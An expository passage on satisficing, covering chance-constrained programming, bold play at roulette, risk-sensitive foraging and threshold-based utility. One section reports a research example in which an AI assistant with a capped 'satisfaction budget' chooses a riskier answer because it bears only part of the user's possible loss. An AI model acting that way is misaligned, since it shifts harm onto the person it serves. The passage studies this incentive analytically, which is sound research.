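The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper connected this aim with Simon's idea of satisficing. With Gifford Symonds, they had developed chance-constrained programming while planning the production and storage of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. It extends linear programming to plans with random quantities by requiring limits to be met with at least a chosen probability. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), Charnes and Cooper considered plans that maximise an expected value (the E-model), minimise a variance (the V-model) or maximise a probability (the P-model). They offered the P-model as a way to study satisficing alongside the more traditional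 objectives.

Suppose an oil company must decide in summer how much to refine for the winter. It accepts only plans with at least a 95% chance of meeting demand. Among these, a company using the E-model takes the plan with the highest expected profit, while one using the P-model might take the plan most likely to earn at least $1 million. The P-model company therefore combines two rules from the earlier grid, setting a minimum probability of meeting demand and maximising the probability of earning enough.

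Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explained why anyone would prefer the P-model. The plan with the highest expected value may have very little chance of achieving that value, while another plan with a somewhat lower expected value has a very good chance of reaching the level the company wants. They observed that people and firms often prefer the second kind of plan, and presented the P-model as a tool for analysing this behaviour.

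They also noticed that the P-model often has many best solutions, because a result above the target counts no more than one that just reaches it. If one plan earns $1 million whenever demand is high, and another earns $5 million in the same circumstances, the two tie, though few owners would be indifferent between them. The company can break the tie by choosing the plan with the higher expected profit, or by adding a chance constraint that requires a higher profit with some lower probability, which Charnes and Kirby's framework allows.

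The size of a shortfall makes no difference either. In *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, Jaillet, Jena and colleagues describe each plan by its tolerance set, the circumstances in which it meets all its requirements. If one plan works in every circumstance in which another works, it must rank at least as high. Two plans with the same tolerance set must therefore rank equally, even if one fails by a dollar and the other by a billion. The paper is concerned with failures whose harm is hard to quantify, such as a late project or an interrupted service. A manager may be able to say what counts as failure in these cases, but not how much worse one failure is than another.

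Financial economists have made a similar case for low incomes. Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, suggest that when returns are too low to pay for what an investor needs to survive, it may be better to treat them all as equally risky than to measure how low they are. This is convincing if every such return has the same consequence. But a pensioner would be much worse off falling 50% short of a comfortable income than falling 5% short.

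Even when the P-model describes the aim correctly, the best plan can be hard to find. Jaillet and colleagues note that it can be hard to compute the probability of success for even a single plan with one requirement and simple random quantities. They propose maximising an easily computed lower limit on that probability instead. Roy had done much the same by minimising an upper limit on the probability of disaster.

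### Gambling below the threshold and caution above it

Since only the chance of reaching T counts, variability can hurt or help. For example, suppose two funds with bell-curve returns both turn 100 into 110 on average, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other has a standard deviation of 20.

| Threshold | Chance of enough, standard deviation 10 | Chance of enough, standard deviation 20 |
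|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 69% |
| 110 | 50% | 50% |
| 115 | 31% | 40% |
| 130 | 2% | 16% |

An investor who needs 100 should take the less variable fund, because the average result is enough and more variation mainly raises the chance of falling short. An investor who needs 115 or 130 should take the more variable fund, because the average result is not enough and only an unusually good year will reach the target. Its unusually bad years are also worse, but such years would miss the target in either fund. When the options' distributions have different shapes, comparing T with the average is only a rough guide, and the agent has to compare the probabilities of reaching T.

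When borrowing is possible, maximising the chance of having enough can mean taking no risk or borrowing without limit, depending on the amount needed. Suppose an investor has 100 and can borrow any amount without interest to buy an asset with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%. If the investor needs 100, holding cash is certain to succeed, but if the investor needs 150, every additional loan raises the chance of having enough.

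| Amount invested | Chance of reaching 150 | Chance of owing more than one owns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 300 | 24% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 14% |

Someone who maximises the chance of having 150 would therefore borrow 900 rather than 200, and would borrow more if a lender allowed it. By this standard, ending the year with 140 is as bad as ending it deep in debt. The target is modest, and investing the original 100 would produce 106 on average, but the investor borrows as much as possible.

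The caution above the threshold can be just as extreme. A person who has exactly enough and maximises the chance of keeping it must refuse a bet with a 99% chance of winning a million coins and a 1% chance of losing one. If the same person were one coin short and had one last bet, they would risk everything else for a 1% chance of winning that coin. An agent that maximises capped expected value would refuse both bets, the second because being one coin short is nearly as good as having enough.

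### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this rule in gambling in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In their story, as Shepp (2009) retells it, the mafia will kill a gambler who does not repay a debt, and a casino is the only way to raise the money in time. Any amount short of the debt is useless to the gambler, who should therefore maximise the probability of reaching it.

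Suppose a gambler has $50, needs $100 and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel. Red covers 18 of the 38 numbers and pays even money, so a bet wins with probability p = 18/38, or 47.4%, and loses with probability q = 20/38. Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two strategies. In timid play, the gambler makes the minimum bet each time. In bold play, she bets all her money or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. Here bold play is a single bet of $50, which succeeds with probability 47.4%.

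To find the chance under timid play with $1 bets, let u(x) be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from x dollars. The next bet leads to x + 1 with probability p and to x − 1 with probability q, so

u(x) = p·u(x + 1) + q·u(x − 1).

This rearranges to

u(x + 1) − u(x) = (q/p) × [u(x) − u(x − 1)].

Each extra dollar therefore adds q/p = 10/9 times as much to the chance of success as the dollar before it. Since u is 0 when the gambler is broke and 1 at the goal of N dollars, adding up these increases gives

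u(x) = [(q/p)ˣ − 1] / [(q/p)ᴺ − 1].

With x = 50 and N = 100, the formula simplifies to 1 / [1 + (10/9)⁵⁰]. Since (10/9)⁵⁰ is about 194, the chance of success is about 0.5%. The formula also works for other fixed stakes if x and N count stakes instead of dollars.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching $100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 47.4% | $50 |
| $25 | 44.8% | $100 |
| $10 | 37.1% | $245 |
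| $5 | 25.9% | $459 |
| $1 | 0.5% | $940 |

The last column explains the decline. Each dollar staked on red loses 1/19 of a dollar on average, because the gambler wins it with probability 18/38 and loses it with probability 20/38. Her average final wealth is therefore $50 minus 1/19 of the average total staked. If she always ends with either $0 or $100, her average final wealth is also $100 times her chance of success. So

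chance of success = (50 − average total staked / 19) / 100.

Her chance is best when she stakes as little money in total as possible. She can't finish at $0 or $100 without losing or winning $50, so she must stake at least $50. A single $50 bet stakes exactly that, so no other series of bets on red can give her a better chance. With $1 bets, she usually wins and loses the same dollars many times, and on average the casino keeps a share of every bet.

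Dubins and Savage's result also covers gamblers who start with other amounts. *Two-person red-and-black games with bet-dependent win probability functions* credits them with proving that bold play is an optimal strategy whenever an even-money bet wins with probability one half or less. With $75, the bold gambler stakes $25, and if she loses she stakes the remaining $50. Her chance of reaching $100 is 18/38 + (20/38 × 18/38), about 72.3%, compared with 7.2% if she makes $1 bets.

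Shepp notes that bold play is not always the only best strategy. A gambler with $37.50 can stake all of it, or stake $12.50 and play boldly from there. Either way, her chance of reaching $100 is 34.2%. The best strategies all avoid unnecessary betting, and staking the largest amount is only one way to do this.

Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, found that when a casino limits the size of each bet, the best strategy also depends on how the limit compares with the goal. With a goal of $100 and a limit of $25, betting as boldly as the limit allows is still optimal, because the limit is exactly a quarter of the goal. With a limit of $30, bold play is not necessarily optimal.

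If the odds favour the gambler, her best strategy is instead to bet as little as possible each time. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows this for games in which all bets must be whole multiples of a basic unit. If red came up on 20 of the 38 numbers, a single $50 bet would succeed with probability 52.6%, but $1 bets would succeed 99.5% of the time. She would gain on average from every dollar staked, so she would want to stake as many dollars as possible before stopping. In a fair game, every strategy that ends at either $0 or $100 succeeds half the time.

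According to Random Services, an online probability text, only the ratio of the starting money to the goal matters with bold play. Turning $5 into $10 is therefore as likely as turning $50 into $100. With $1 bets, the chance of doubling the money is 37.1% starting from $5 but only 0.5% starting from $50. Winning or losing the larger sum takes many more $1 bets, so the gambler bets more money in total.

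A gambler who can also bet on single numbers can do slightly better than bold play on red. A single-number bet wins with probability 1/38 and pays 35 to 1, so its average loss per dollar is the same as on red. She can start by staking $1.43, enough to bring her to $100 if she wins, and increase the stake after each loss so that one win would still bring her to $100. She will sometimes win after staking only a few dollars, which lowers the average total staked. If the casino accepts any fraction of a dollar, this raises her chance to about 48.1%, so she has a reason to prefer the longer odds if she wants to maximise the probability of sufficiency.

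Keeping the $50 has a higher expected value than betting it, since the bold gambler finishes with $47.37 on average. It also has a higher capped expected value, for the same reason. Betting is better only on the third measure, the probability of sufficiency, because someone who needs $100 has no chance of having enough if they keep the $50.

### What has been gained and how much time is left

In a series of decisions, an agent that maximises its chance of having enough has to keep track of how much it already has, because its earlier gains determine how much more it needs. This can change which option is best even when the options stay the same. An agent that maximises the expected total can ignore its earlier gains unless they affect its later opportunities, because they add the same amount to every option.

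A bird must collect a certain amount of food before dark to survive the night. At each choice it can visit a safe patch, which always gives 2 units, or a risky patch, which gives 4 units or nothing with equal probability. Both patches give 2 units on average. Working backwards from the last choice gives the best plan. With one choice left, the bird should visit the patch more likely to supply what it still needs. With two left, the best patch depends on how much the bird might still need after visiting each one, and its chance of getting that amount with the last choice. The table gives the best patch to visit next and the bird's chance of surviving if it follows the best plan.

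| Food still needed | One choice left | Two choices left | Three choices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe, 100% | Either, 100% | Either, 100% |
| 4 | Risky, 50% | Safe, 100% | Either, 100% |
| 6 | Either, 0% | Either, 50% | Safe, 100% |
| 8 | Either, 0% | Risky, 25% | Risky, 62.5% |

A bird that needs 8 units and has three choices left should start with the risky patch. If it finds 4 units there, two visits to the safe patch will guarantee its survival. If it finds nothing, it must visit the risky patch twice more and succeed both times. Its overall chance of survival is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4), or 62.5%. Visiting the risky patch all three times would give it a 50% chance, and visiting only the safe patch would leave it to starve. The best plan therefore uses both patches, and the bird's next choice depends on how much it has found so far.

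The general version of this problem uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen act. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, proves that finding the policy most likely to reach a target total is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. The problem is hard because different sequences of rewards can produce many different running totals, and the best act may depend on the total so far. If the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, there are few enough possible totals to fill in a table like the bird's, and Xu and Mannor gave an algorithm for such cases.

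*On the Objective Function for the Sequential P-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* (1971) describes a related difficulty in applying Charnes and Cooper's P-model to a sequence of decisions. The function to be maximised is not quasiconcave, except for one special form of the objective. A planner who keeps making small improvements may therefore stop at a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one.

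A lower limit on resources can change an agent's behaviour in similar ways even if the agent has no target. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among acts with random rewards. In the survival version, rewards add to or subtract from a budget, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward, but it can never lose more than it has.

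Their example is an AI assistant that helps a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. Asking always adds 1 to the budget. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

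Now suppose the budget is 10 and only one answer remains. The assistant can lose at most 10, so both bad results count as −10 in its calculation. The moderate answer is then worth 8 and the detailed answer 9, so the assistant gives the detailed one. The person still suffers the full loss of 100 if that answer goes wrong, and would have done better on average with the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this to limited liability, in which the owners of a bankrupt company don't have to pay all its debts.

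The number of remaining rounds can reverse the choice. If the budget is 40 and one answer remains, the detailed answer is worth 7.5 to the assistant and the moderate one 7. If three answers remain, working backwards, as for the bird, gives 20.9 for starting with the detailed answer and 21.3 for starting with the moderate one. A bad detailed answer would end the conversation and deprive the assistant of two more chances to earn rewards, while a bad moderate answer would leave a budget of 20.

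Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, such an agent takes the act with the highest expected reward. The budget their proof requires falls as the end approaches. When its budget is closer to zero, the agent may become more cautious, to protect its future rewards, or less cautious, because someone else will bear part of the loss. When the assistant gambles, then, it does so because it bears only part of a large loss, whereas the bold gambler does so because she needs a large win.

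### Do people and animals behave this way?

If people care about reaching a target, raising or lowering every possible result by the same amount should sometimes change their choice. Suppose a safe gamble pays 5 or 15 with equal probability and a risky one pays −20 or 40, also with equal probability, so both average 10. Someone whose target is to avoid a loss would take the safe gamble, which never loses money. If every result falls by 20, the safe gamble always loses money but the risky one still has an even chance of a gain, so they should switch.

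John Payne, Dan Laughhunn and Roy Crum tested this idea in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (1980). In three experiments, they offered people pairs of gambles, then shifted all the outcomes in a pair by the same amount, which changed where the outcomes fell relative to an assumed target. These shifts could reverse people's choices, as expected if people care about targets. But the reversals don't show that people maximise the probability of reaching a target, because people might also consider the size of gains and losses and become more willing to take risks when they face losses.

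A more demanding test is whether the value people place on a result jumps at the target. In the aspiration-level model, people care about expected utility and also give extra weight to the overall probability of success. A small improvement that moves a result from just below the target to just above it should therefore matter much more than an equal improvement elsewhere. Enrico Diecidue, Moshe Levy and Jeroen van de Ven tested the model in the laboratory in *No Aspiration to Win?* (2015) and found little support for it. Their result is evidence against a sharp jump at the targets they tested, but people might still use targets in other settings, such as when a real debt falls due.

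A small bird that runs out of energy overnight dies, however close it came to having enough. In *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1981), David Stephens worked out how a bird should forage to minimise its chance of starving before morning. If it makes many small finds during the day, its total intake roughly follows a bell curve, so it should maximise its expected intake minus its requirement, divided by the standard deviation of its intake. This is Roy's calculation, with starvation instead of financial disaster. When two food sources have the same average, the bird should choose the less variable one if it expects to have enough and the more variable one if it doesn't. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

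Thomas Caraco and colleagues had reported such a switch in *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1980). They let yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds tended to prefer the fixed number when their expected intake exceeded their needs, and the variable number when it fell short. Birds that simply maximised their expected intake would have had no reason to prefer either.

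Later experiments have not consistently confirmed the energy-budget rule, as Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden describe in *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (2013). One difficulty is that animals tend to avoid variable amounts of food but prefer variable delays before food arrives, which the rule doesn't explain. This difference may come from how animals perceive and remember amounts and times. An animal can therefore prefer a variable source for reasons unrelated to whether it expects to survive the night.

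An animal could also switch between caution and risk without calculating its chance of survival. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a simple learning rule that produces a similar switch. For each option, the agent subtracts its aspiration level from the average reward it has received from that option, then multiplies the result by the option's share of all past trials. It picks the option with the highest score.

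Suppose an agent has tried one option 80 times and another 20 times, and both have paid 0.6 on average. If its aspiration level is 0.5, the familiar option scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the other scores 0.02, so the agent stays with the familiar one. If its aspiration level is 0.7, the scores are −0.08 and −0.02, so the agent switches to the less familiar one. Shinriki and colleagues consider this switch consistent with the findings on foraging. However, the agent is switching between familiar and unfamiliar options, not between steady and variable ones.

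In their simulations, an agent never stopped exploring if no option could meet its aspiration level. When the agent could adjust that level to what it had observed, it lost less relative to always choosing the best option. This resembles Simon's suggestion that people lower their aspirations when they find nothing acceptable. The starving bird cannot do the same, because its body determines how much food it needs.

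## Can these rules be restated as maximising expected utility?

Only the rules that look for the highest score can be restated as maximising expected utility. An agent that maximises the probability of sufficiency, like the bold gambler or the hungry bird, is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with an unusual utility function. Rules that set a bar, such as an expected-value threshold or a chance constraint, only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, and reading that sorting as a preference conflicts with the axioms of expected utility.

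### A utility of one or zero

Simon's scale of ones and zeros can serve as a utility function. With a utility of 1 for outcomes of at least T and 0 for all others, an option's expected utility is

E[u(X)] = 1 × P(X ≥ T) + 0 × P(X < T) = P(X ≥ T),

so the option with the highest expected utility is also the one most likely to yield enough. Among the three options from earlier, with T at 10, that is B (a 60% chance of 10) rather than A (9 for certain) or C (a 15% chance of 100).

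This "satisficer" therefore maximises a bounded utility. The bound makes long shots unattractive, but it gives the agent no reason to stop at any particular probability. An agent that maximises capped expected value also has a bounded utility, u(x) = min(x, T), which rises steadily up to T and is flat beyond it.

*Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) applies the one-or-zero utility to a financial market. An investor has a fixed budget and wants to reach a wealth of b, more than safe interest would provide, at a fixed date. The best strategy is essentially to end with either b or nothing. Wealth beyond b adds no utility, and neither does wealth that falls short of it, so the investor gives up both to have exactly b in as many circumstances as possible.

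### When the threshold is uncertain

People often don't know exactly how much is enough. A government contractor may have precise specifications to meet, but a commercial firm usually has to guess what its customers will require, as Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) point out in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. In such cases, the threshold T is a random quantity too.

Let U(x) be the probability that T is at most x, or in other words the probability that x will turn out to be enough. This is the cumulative distribution function of the threshold. If the threshold is independent of the outcome, the chance of having enough is found by taking each possible outcome, multiplying its probability by the chance that it is enough, and adding up the results:

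P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = E[U(X)].

The last expression is an expected utility, with U as the utility function. Suppose T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. Then U(x) is x/20 up to 20 and 1 beyond that. Option A scores 9/20 = 0.45, B scores 0.6 × 10/20 = 0.30, and C scores 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The average threshold is still 10, but the best choice is now A instead of B.

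| Threshold | A | B | C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | B |
| Anywhere from 8 to 12 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | B |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | A |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | A |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | C |

Option B loses half its score as soon as the threshold might be slightly above or below 10, because it never pays more than 10. Option A's score rises, because 9 may now be enough. If the range of possible thresholds is centred on 10, A scores higher than B once that range is wider than 7.5 to 12.5.

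In the last two rows, a threshold anywhere from 0 to 10 gives the capped expected values from the original example (9, 6 and 1.5) divided by 10, and a threshold anywhere from 0 to 100 gives the ordinary expected values (9, 6 and 15) divided by 100. So in this example, all three measures are probabilities of having enough, and they differ only in how uncertain the agent is about what "enough" means.

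Replacing an uncertain threshold with its average can therefore lead to the wrong choice. A business owner who might need anything from 0 to 20 should prefer A, but a manager told to aim for 10 will pick B. Abbas and Matheson observe in *Utility-Probability Duality* that firms that set fixed performance targets in effect impose a one-or-zero utility on their managers, which often leads them to choices the owner wouldn't make.

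Their remedy is to calculate a separate target for each option, set so that the manager's chance of exceeding it equals the owner's expected utility from that option. In one example, the result can be anywhere from $0 to $200, with $100 the most likely, and the decision maker is strongly averse to risk. The expected utility is about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the matching target is about $44, although the average result is $100. A manager who picks the option most likely to meet its target also picks the one the owner likes best. But the owner has to know the whole utility function to calculate these targets, so the method makes delegation easier but doesn't simplify the owner's problem.

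### Is every maximiser a satisficer?

The equivalence also works in reverse. Any utility function that never falls as outcomes improve, and that has a lowest and a highest value, can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Apart from a technical condition on jumps, the rescaled function is the cumulative distribution function of a random threshold. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises its chance of meeting that threshold.

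Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that maximising expected utility can be restated as maximising the probability of meeting an uncertain target when a gamble's probabilities are known. Bordley and LiCalzi extended this result to Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. They concluded that nobody can tell from the choices of a person who obeys these axioms which of the two the person is maximising.

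This doesn't show that maximisers have a threshold in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested three things the random threshold might represent: what the agent would get by declining all the gambles, the agent's doubts about the right threshold, or what someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admitted that none of these entirely convinced them. Abbas and Matheson prefer to keep beliefs and preferences separate, so that a utility of 0.45 for 9 units expresses how much a person wants 9 units, not how likely 9 units are to be enough.

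The two readings differ in how a saver should respond to new information. A saver who is unsure how much a pension must cover should revise the threshold on learning that rents will rise, but the same news gives no reason to change the preferences of a saver who simply cares less about each additional coin. Calling both of them satisficers would hide this difference and make the term apply to almost everyone.

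The threshold reading does give an intuitive account of attitudes to risk. The slope of U at any point is the probability density of the threshold at that point. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, U rises steeply at first and then flattens, like the utility function of a cautious person. If the threshold is probably close to what the person has now, U is S-shaped, so the person is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses. This switch is more gradual than the one around a fixed threshold.

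Bordley and LiCalzi use this to predict how today's attitudes should carry over to decisions about the future. Suppose the threshold follows a bell curve with a variance of 9, and its centre drifts at random, adding 1 to the variance each year. Seen from today, the threshold in sixteen years has a variance of 25, so its standard deviation grows from 3 to 5. This flattens the S-shape, so the person should be less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses than today's preferences would suggest.

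### A threshold that moves with the outcome

The derivation assumed that the threshold and the outcome are independent, which can easily be false. Bordley and LiCalzi's example is inflation, which affects both what an investment pays and how much the investor needs. A saver might need 10 if prices stay the same and 20 if they double, with both equally likely.

| | Prices stay the same | Prices double | Chance of enough |
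|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 10 | 20 | |
| Fund 1 pays | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Fund 2 pays | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Both funds have an even chance of paying 10 or 20, so every utility function for money ranks them equally. If U(x) is the probability that x meets the threshold, then U(10) = 0.5 and U(20) = 1, and each fund has an expected utility of 0.75. But Fund 1 always provides enough, while Fund 2 does so only half the time.

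Here the saver can restore the equivalence by measuring everything in today's prices. Fund 1 then always pays 10, Fund 2 pays 20 or 5, and the saver always needs 10. The one-or-zero utility now gives the right scores, 1 for Fund 1 and 0.5 for Fund 2.

People may also raise their standards when they receive a promising offer, which again makes the threshold depend on the option. Some of these adjustments make no difference. Suppose the new threshold is 30% of the option's outcome plus 70% of the original threshold. The outcome reaches the new threshold exactly when it reaches the original one, so the agent can keep using the original. Other adjustments are incompatible with maximising expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that thresholds that depend on the gamble being considered can reproduce Mark Machina's 1982 model, a well-known alternative to expected utility theory.

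### Rules that only sort

An expected-value threshold and a chance constraint each sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, without ranking the options within either class. An agent who follows either rule can be described as maximising a score that is 1 for acceptable options and 0 for unacceptable ones. This score is assigned to each option as a whole, whereas an expected utility is an average of scores assigned to the option's possible outcomes.

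A ranking by expected utility cannot have exactly two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. If acceptable options had an expected utility of 1 and unacceptable ones had 0, a coin flip between one of each would have 0.5 and form a third class.

Suppose the sorting is nevertheless read as a preference, so that the agent prefers every acceptable option to every unacceptable one and is indifferent within each class. This preference is complete, because it covers any two options, and transitive. It violates independence, the axiom that makes expected utility an average. Castagnoli and Li Calzi take their version of the axiom from Jean-Michel Grandmont. It requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to stay indifferent when both are combined with the same chance of the same third option.

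An agent with an expected-value threshold of 10 is indifferent between 10 for certain and 30 for certain, since both are acceptable. If a coin flip then decides whether the agent receives the chosen amount or nothing, the expected values fall to 5 and 15, and only the second is still acceptable. A chance constraint at 0.5 fails in the same way. Both 10 for certain and option B satisfy it, but after the coin flip their probabilities of sufficiency are 0.5 and 0.3, so only the first is still acceptable.

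Thresholds also violate Grandmont's continuity axiom, which implies that a series of options, each no better than some fixed option, cannot approach a limit that is better than that option. With a threshold of 10, guaranteed payments of 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on are all unacceptable, but they approach 10, which is acceptable. The one-or-zero utility violates this axiom too, although it satisfies independence. Simon's demand for certainty satisfies Grandmont's independence axiom but has an additional problem with continuity, because any chance of failure, however small, makes an option unacceptable.

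These violations are less damaging if the sorting is not read as a preference, and it need not be. A diner can find two meals acceptable and still like one better, so the sorting may reflect a finer scale of value. Bouyssou and Marchant, in *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, start from a person who judges options only as "attractive" or "unattractive", and give conditions under which these judgements imply a utility function and a set of probabilities. For instance, suppose a person accepts a gamble on 20 or nothing only when the chance of winning is at least 0.5, and a gamble on 100 or nothing only when it is at least 0.1. This suggests that 100 is worth five times as much as 20 to that person.

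This becomes an actual problem when an agent combines a threshold with a rule for choosing among the options that meet it. Consider a planner who takes the option with the highest expected value among those with at least a 0.5 chance of yielding enough. Offered B and C, the planner takes B, because C has only a 0.15 chance. Now suppose a coin flip comes first. Heads pays 10, and tails gives the planner the option they have chosen.

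| Choice | Chance of enough | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 6 |
| C | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10 on heads, B on tails | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10 on heads, C on tails | 0.575 | 12.5 |

Both plans now pass, so the planner chooses C. If the coin lands tails and the planner can reconsider, the choice is again between B and C, and the planner switches to B. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this, because the payment on heads adds the same amount to both plans.

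A threshold rule can agree with expected utility when the person sets the threshold with the whole range of options in view. In *A satisficing approach to eliciting risk preferences*, Berg, Prakhya and Ranganathan (2018) asked people to name the worst outcome they would accept. Each answer picked out one gamble, and gambles with a lower worst outcome had a higher best outcome. They show that choosing the most preferred worst outcome is equivalent to dividing savings between a safe bond and a risky asset according to a particular degree of risk aversion. In this task, people maximise when they set the threshold, because they weigh the worst outcome against the best one.

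### Giving credit for a near miss

Critics commonly object that the one-or-zero utility treats falling just short as total failure, which suits buying a ferry ticket but not saving for a pension. If the agent is unsure of the threshold, much of this problem disappears, because 9.99 is then almost as likely to be enough as 10. If the agent knows the threshold and a near miss is still much better than a disaster, the agent needs a different measure.

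Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the probabilities of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility. If every outcome counts as one or the other, their idea comes down to

score = E[u(X)] + k × P(X ≥ T),

where u is an ordinary utility function and k is the extra value of having enough. This is still expected-utility maximisation. The combined utility follows u below the threshold, jumps by k at T, and follows u again from the higher level.

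Suppose u(x) = x and k = 5. An agent with 9 would swap it for an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 4. This lowers the expected value to 8.8, but the gamble scores 8.8 + 4 = 12.8. With 11, the agent would refuse a fair coin flip between 9 and 13, which scores 13.5, against 16 for keeping the 11. One utility function thus accounts for both risk-seeking and caution, as Diecidue and van de Ven intended.

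The drawback is that a threshold alone no longer determines the choice, because the agent must also specify u and k. With u(x) = x, option C is best as long as k is below 20, so an option with a 15% chance of having enough can beat one with a 60% chance. If u is capped at 10, A is best while k is below 5, and B is best above that. The jump also remains, and when Diecidue and colleagues later looked for one at zero in people's choices, they did not find it.

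Brown and Sim (2009), in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, take a different approach and ask what any sensible measure of meeting a target should look like. As Huang (2018), in *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking*, restates it, they impose four conditions on the score:

- An option that always reaches the target gets the highest possible score.
- An option that always falls short gets zero.
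- An option that does at least as well as another in every circumstance scores at least as high.
- As a fixed bonus added to every outcome shrinks to nothing, the score returns to what it was without the bonus.

The probability of sufficiency meets all four conditions, but so do measures that take account of the size of a shortfall. One such measure is 1 minus the smallest share of an option's worst outcomes whose average reaches the target. For example, if the target is 10, two options might each have a 90% chance of paying 20. In the remaining cases, the first pays 8 and the second loses 40. Both have a probability of sufficiency of 0.9. The first option's worst 12% of outcomes average exactly 10, so it scores 0.88 on this measure. The second scores only 0.4, because it takes the worst 60% of its outcomes to reach that average.

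Brown and Sim single out a class of measures that reward diversification, which includes the average-based score. Suppose an investment pays 15 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Splitting the money equally between two such independent investments lowers the probability of reaching 10 from 0.9 to 0.81, because both must now succeed. An agent that maximises this probability would therefore put everything into one of them. The average-based score is 0.7 either way, so it gives no reason to avoid splitting. Measures in Brown and Sim's class also make the best portfolio easier to compute.

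Despite these advantages, Brown and Sim's approach does nothing for a certain near miss, which was the most obvious version of the complaint. Their second condition gives option A a score of zero under every satisficing measure, because 9 for certain always falls short of 10. The average-based measure also gives zero to any option whose expected value is below the target, so B scores zero too. The long shot C comes first with about 0.06, because its large prize makes up for its many failures.

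The average-based measure also gives up independence. It scores both A and B at zero, but if a coin flip gives the agent either 30 or the chosen option, the plan with A scores 0.475 and the plan with B scores 0.4. Some researchers regard this as an advantage, since real people also violate independence. Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2009), in *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory*, report that their related approach can accommodate two patterns of choice that expected utility cannot explain. In Maurice Allais's paradox, people give special weight to certainty, and in Daniel Ellsberg's, they prefer bets with known odds.

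## How do the rules behave when choices repeat or affect many people?

Doctors, charities and governments make many choices, mostly on behalf of other people, so it matters how the results add up and who goes without when there is not enough. "Good enough" also becomes a moral standard in these cases, and philosophers have argued over whether it is acceptable at all.

### Three readings of a duty to do enough good

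Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Its usual form requires the best available act, which many people find too demanding. Satisficing consequentialism requires only an act that is good enough. When nobody can foresee the consequences, that could mean any of three things:

- The actual outcome must be high enough: X turns out to be at least T.
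- The expected value must be high enough: E[X] ≥ T.
- The probability of a sufficient outcome must be high enough: P(X ≥ T) is at least p, or as high as possible.

Suppose a doctor gives a treatment that works 99% of the time, and the patient dies. On the actual-outcome reading, she acted wrongly, while a colleague whose reckless treatment happened to work acted rightly. People who accept this usually distinguish whether an act is right from whether it deserves blame. But a doctor who is still deciding can't use a standard she can check only afterwards.

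The debate over satisficing has mostly not settled which reading to use, because its standard examples have known outcomes. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley argued that every version of the view permits people to prevent good things for no reason. Suppose the threshold T is 10 and an outcome worth 100 will occur if the agent does nothing. The agent is permitted to reduce it to 10 because 10 is enough, even though nobody gains. Bradley refers to the value of an act's consequences, which suggests the actual-outcome reading, but his objection applies to all three readings because they agree when nothing is uncertain.

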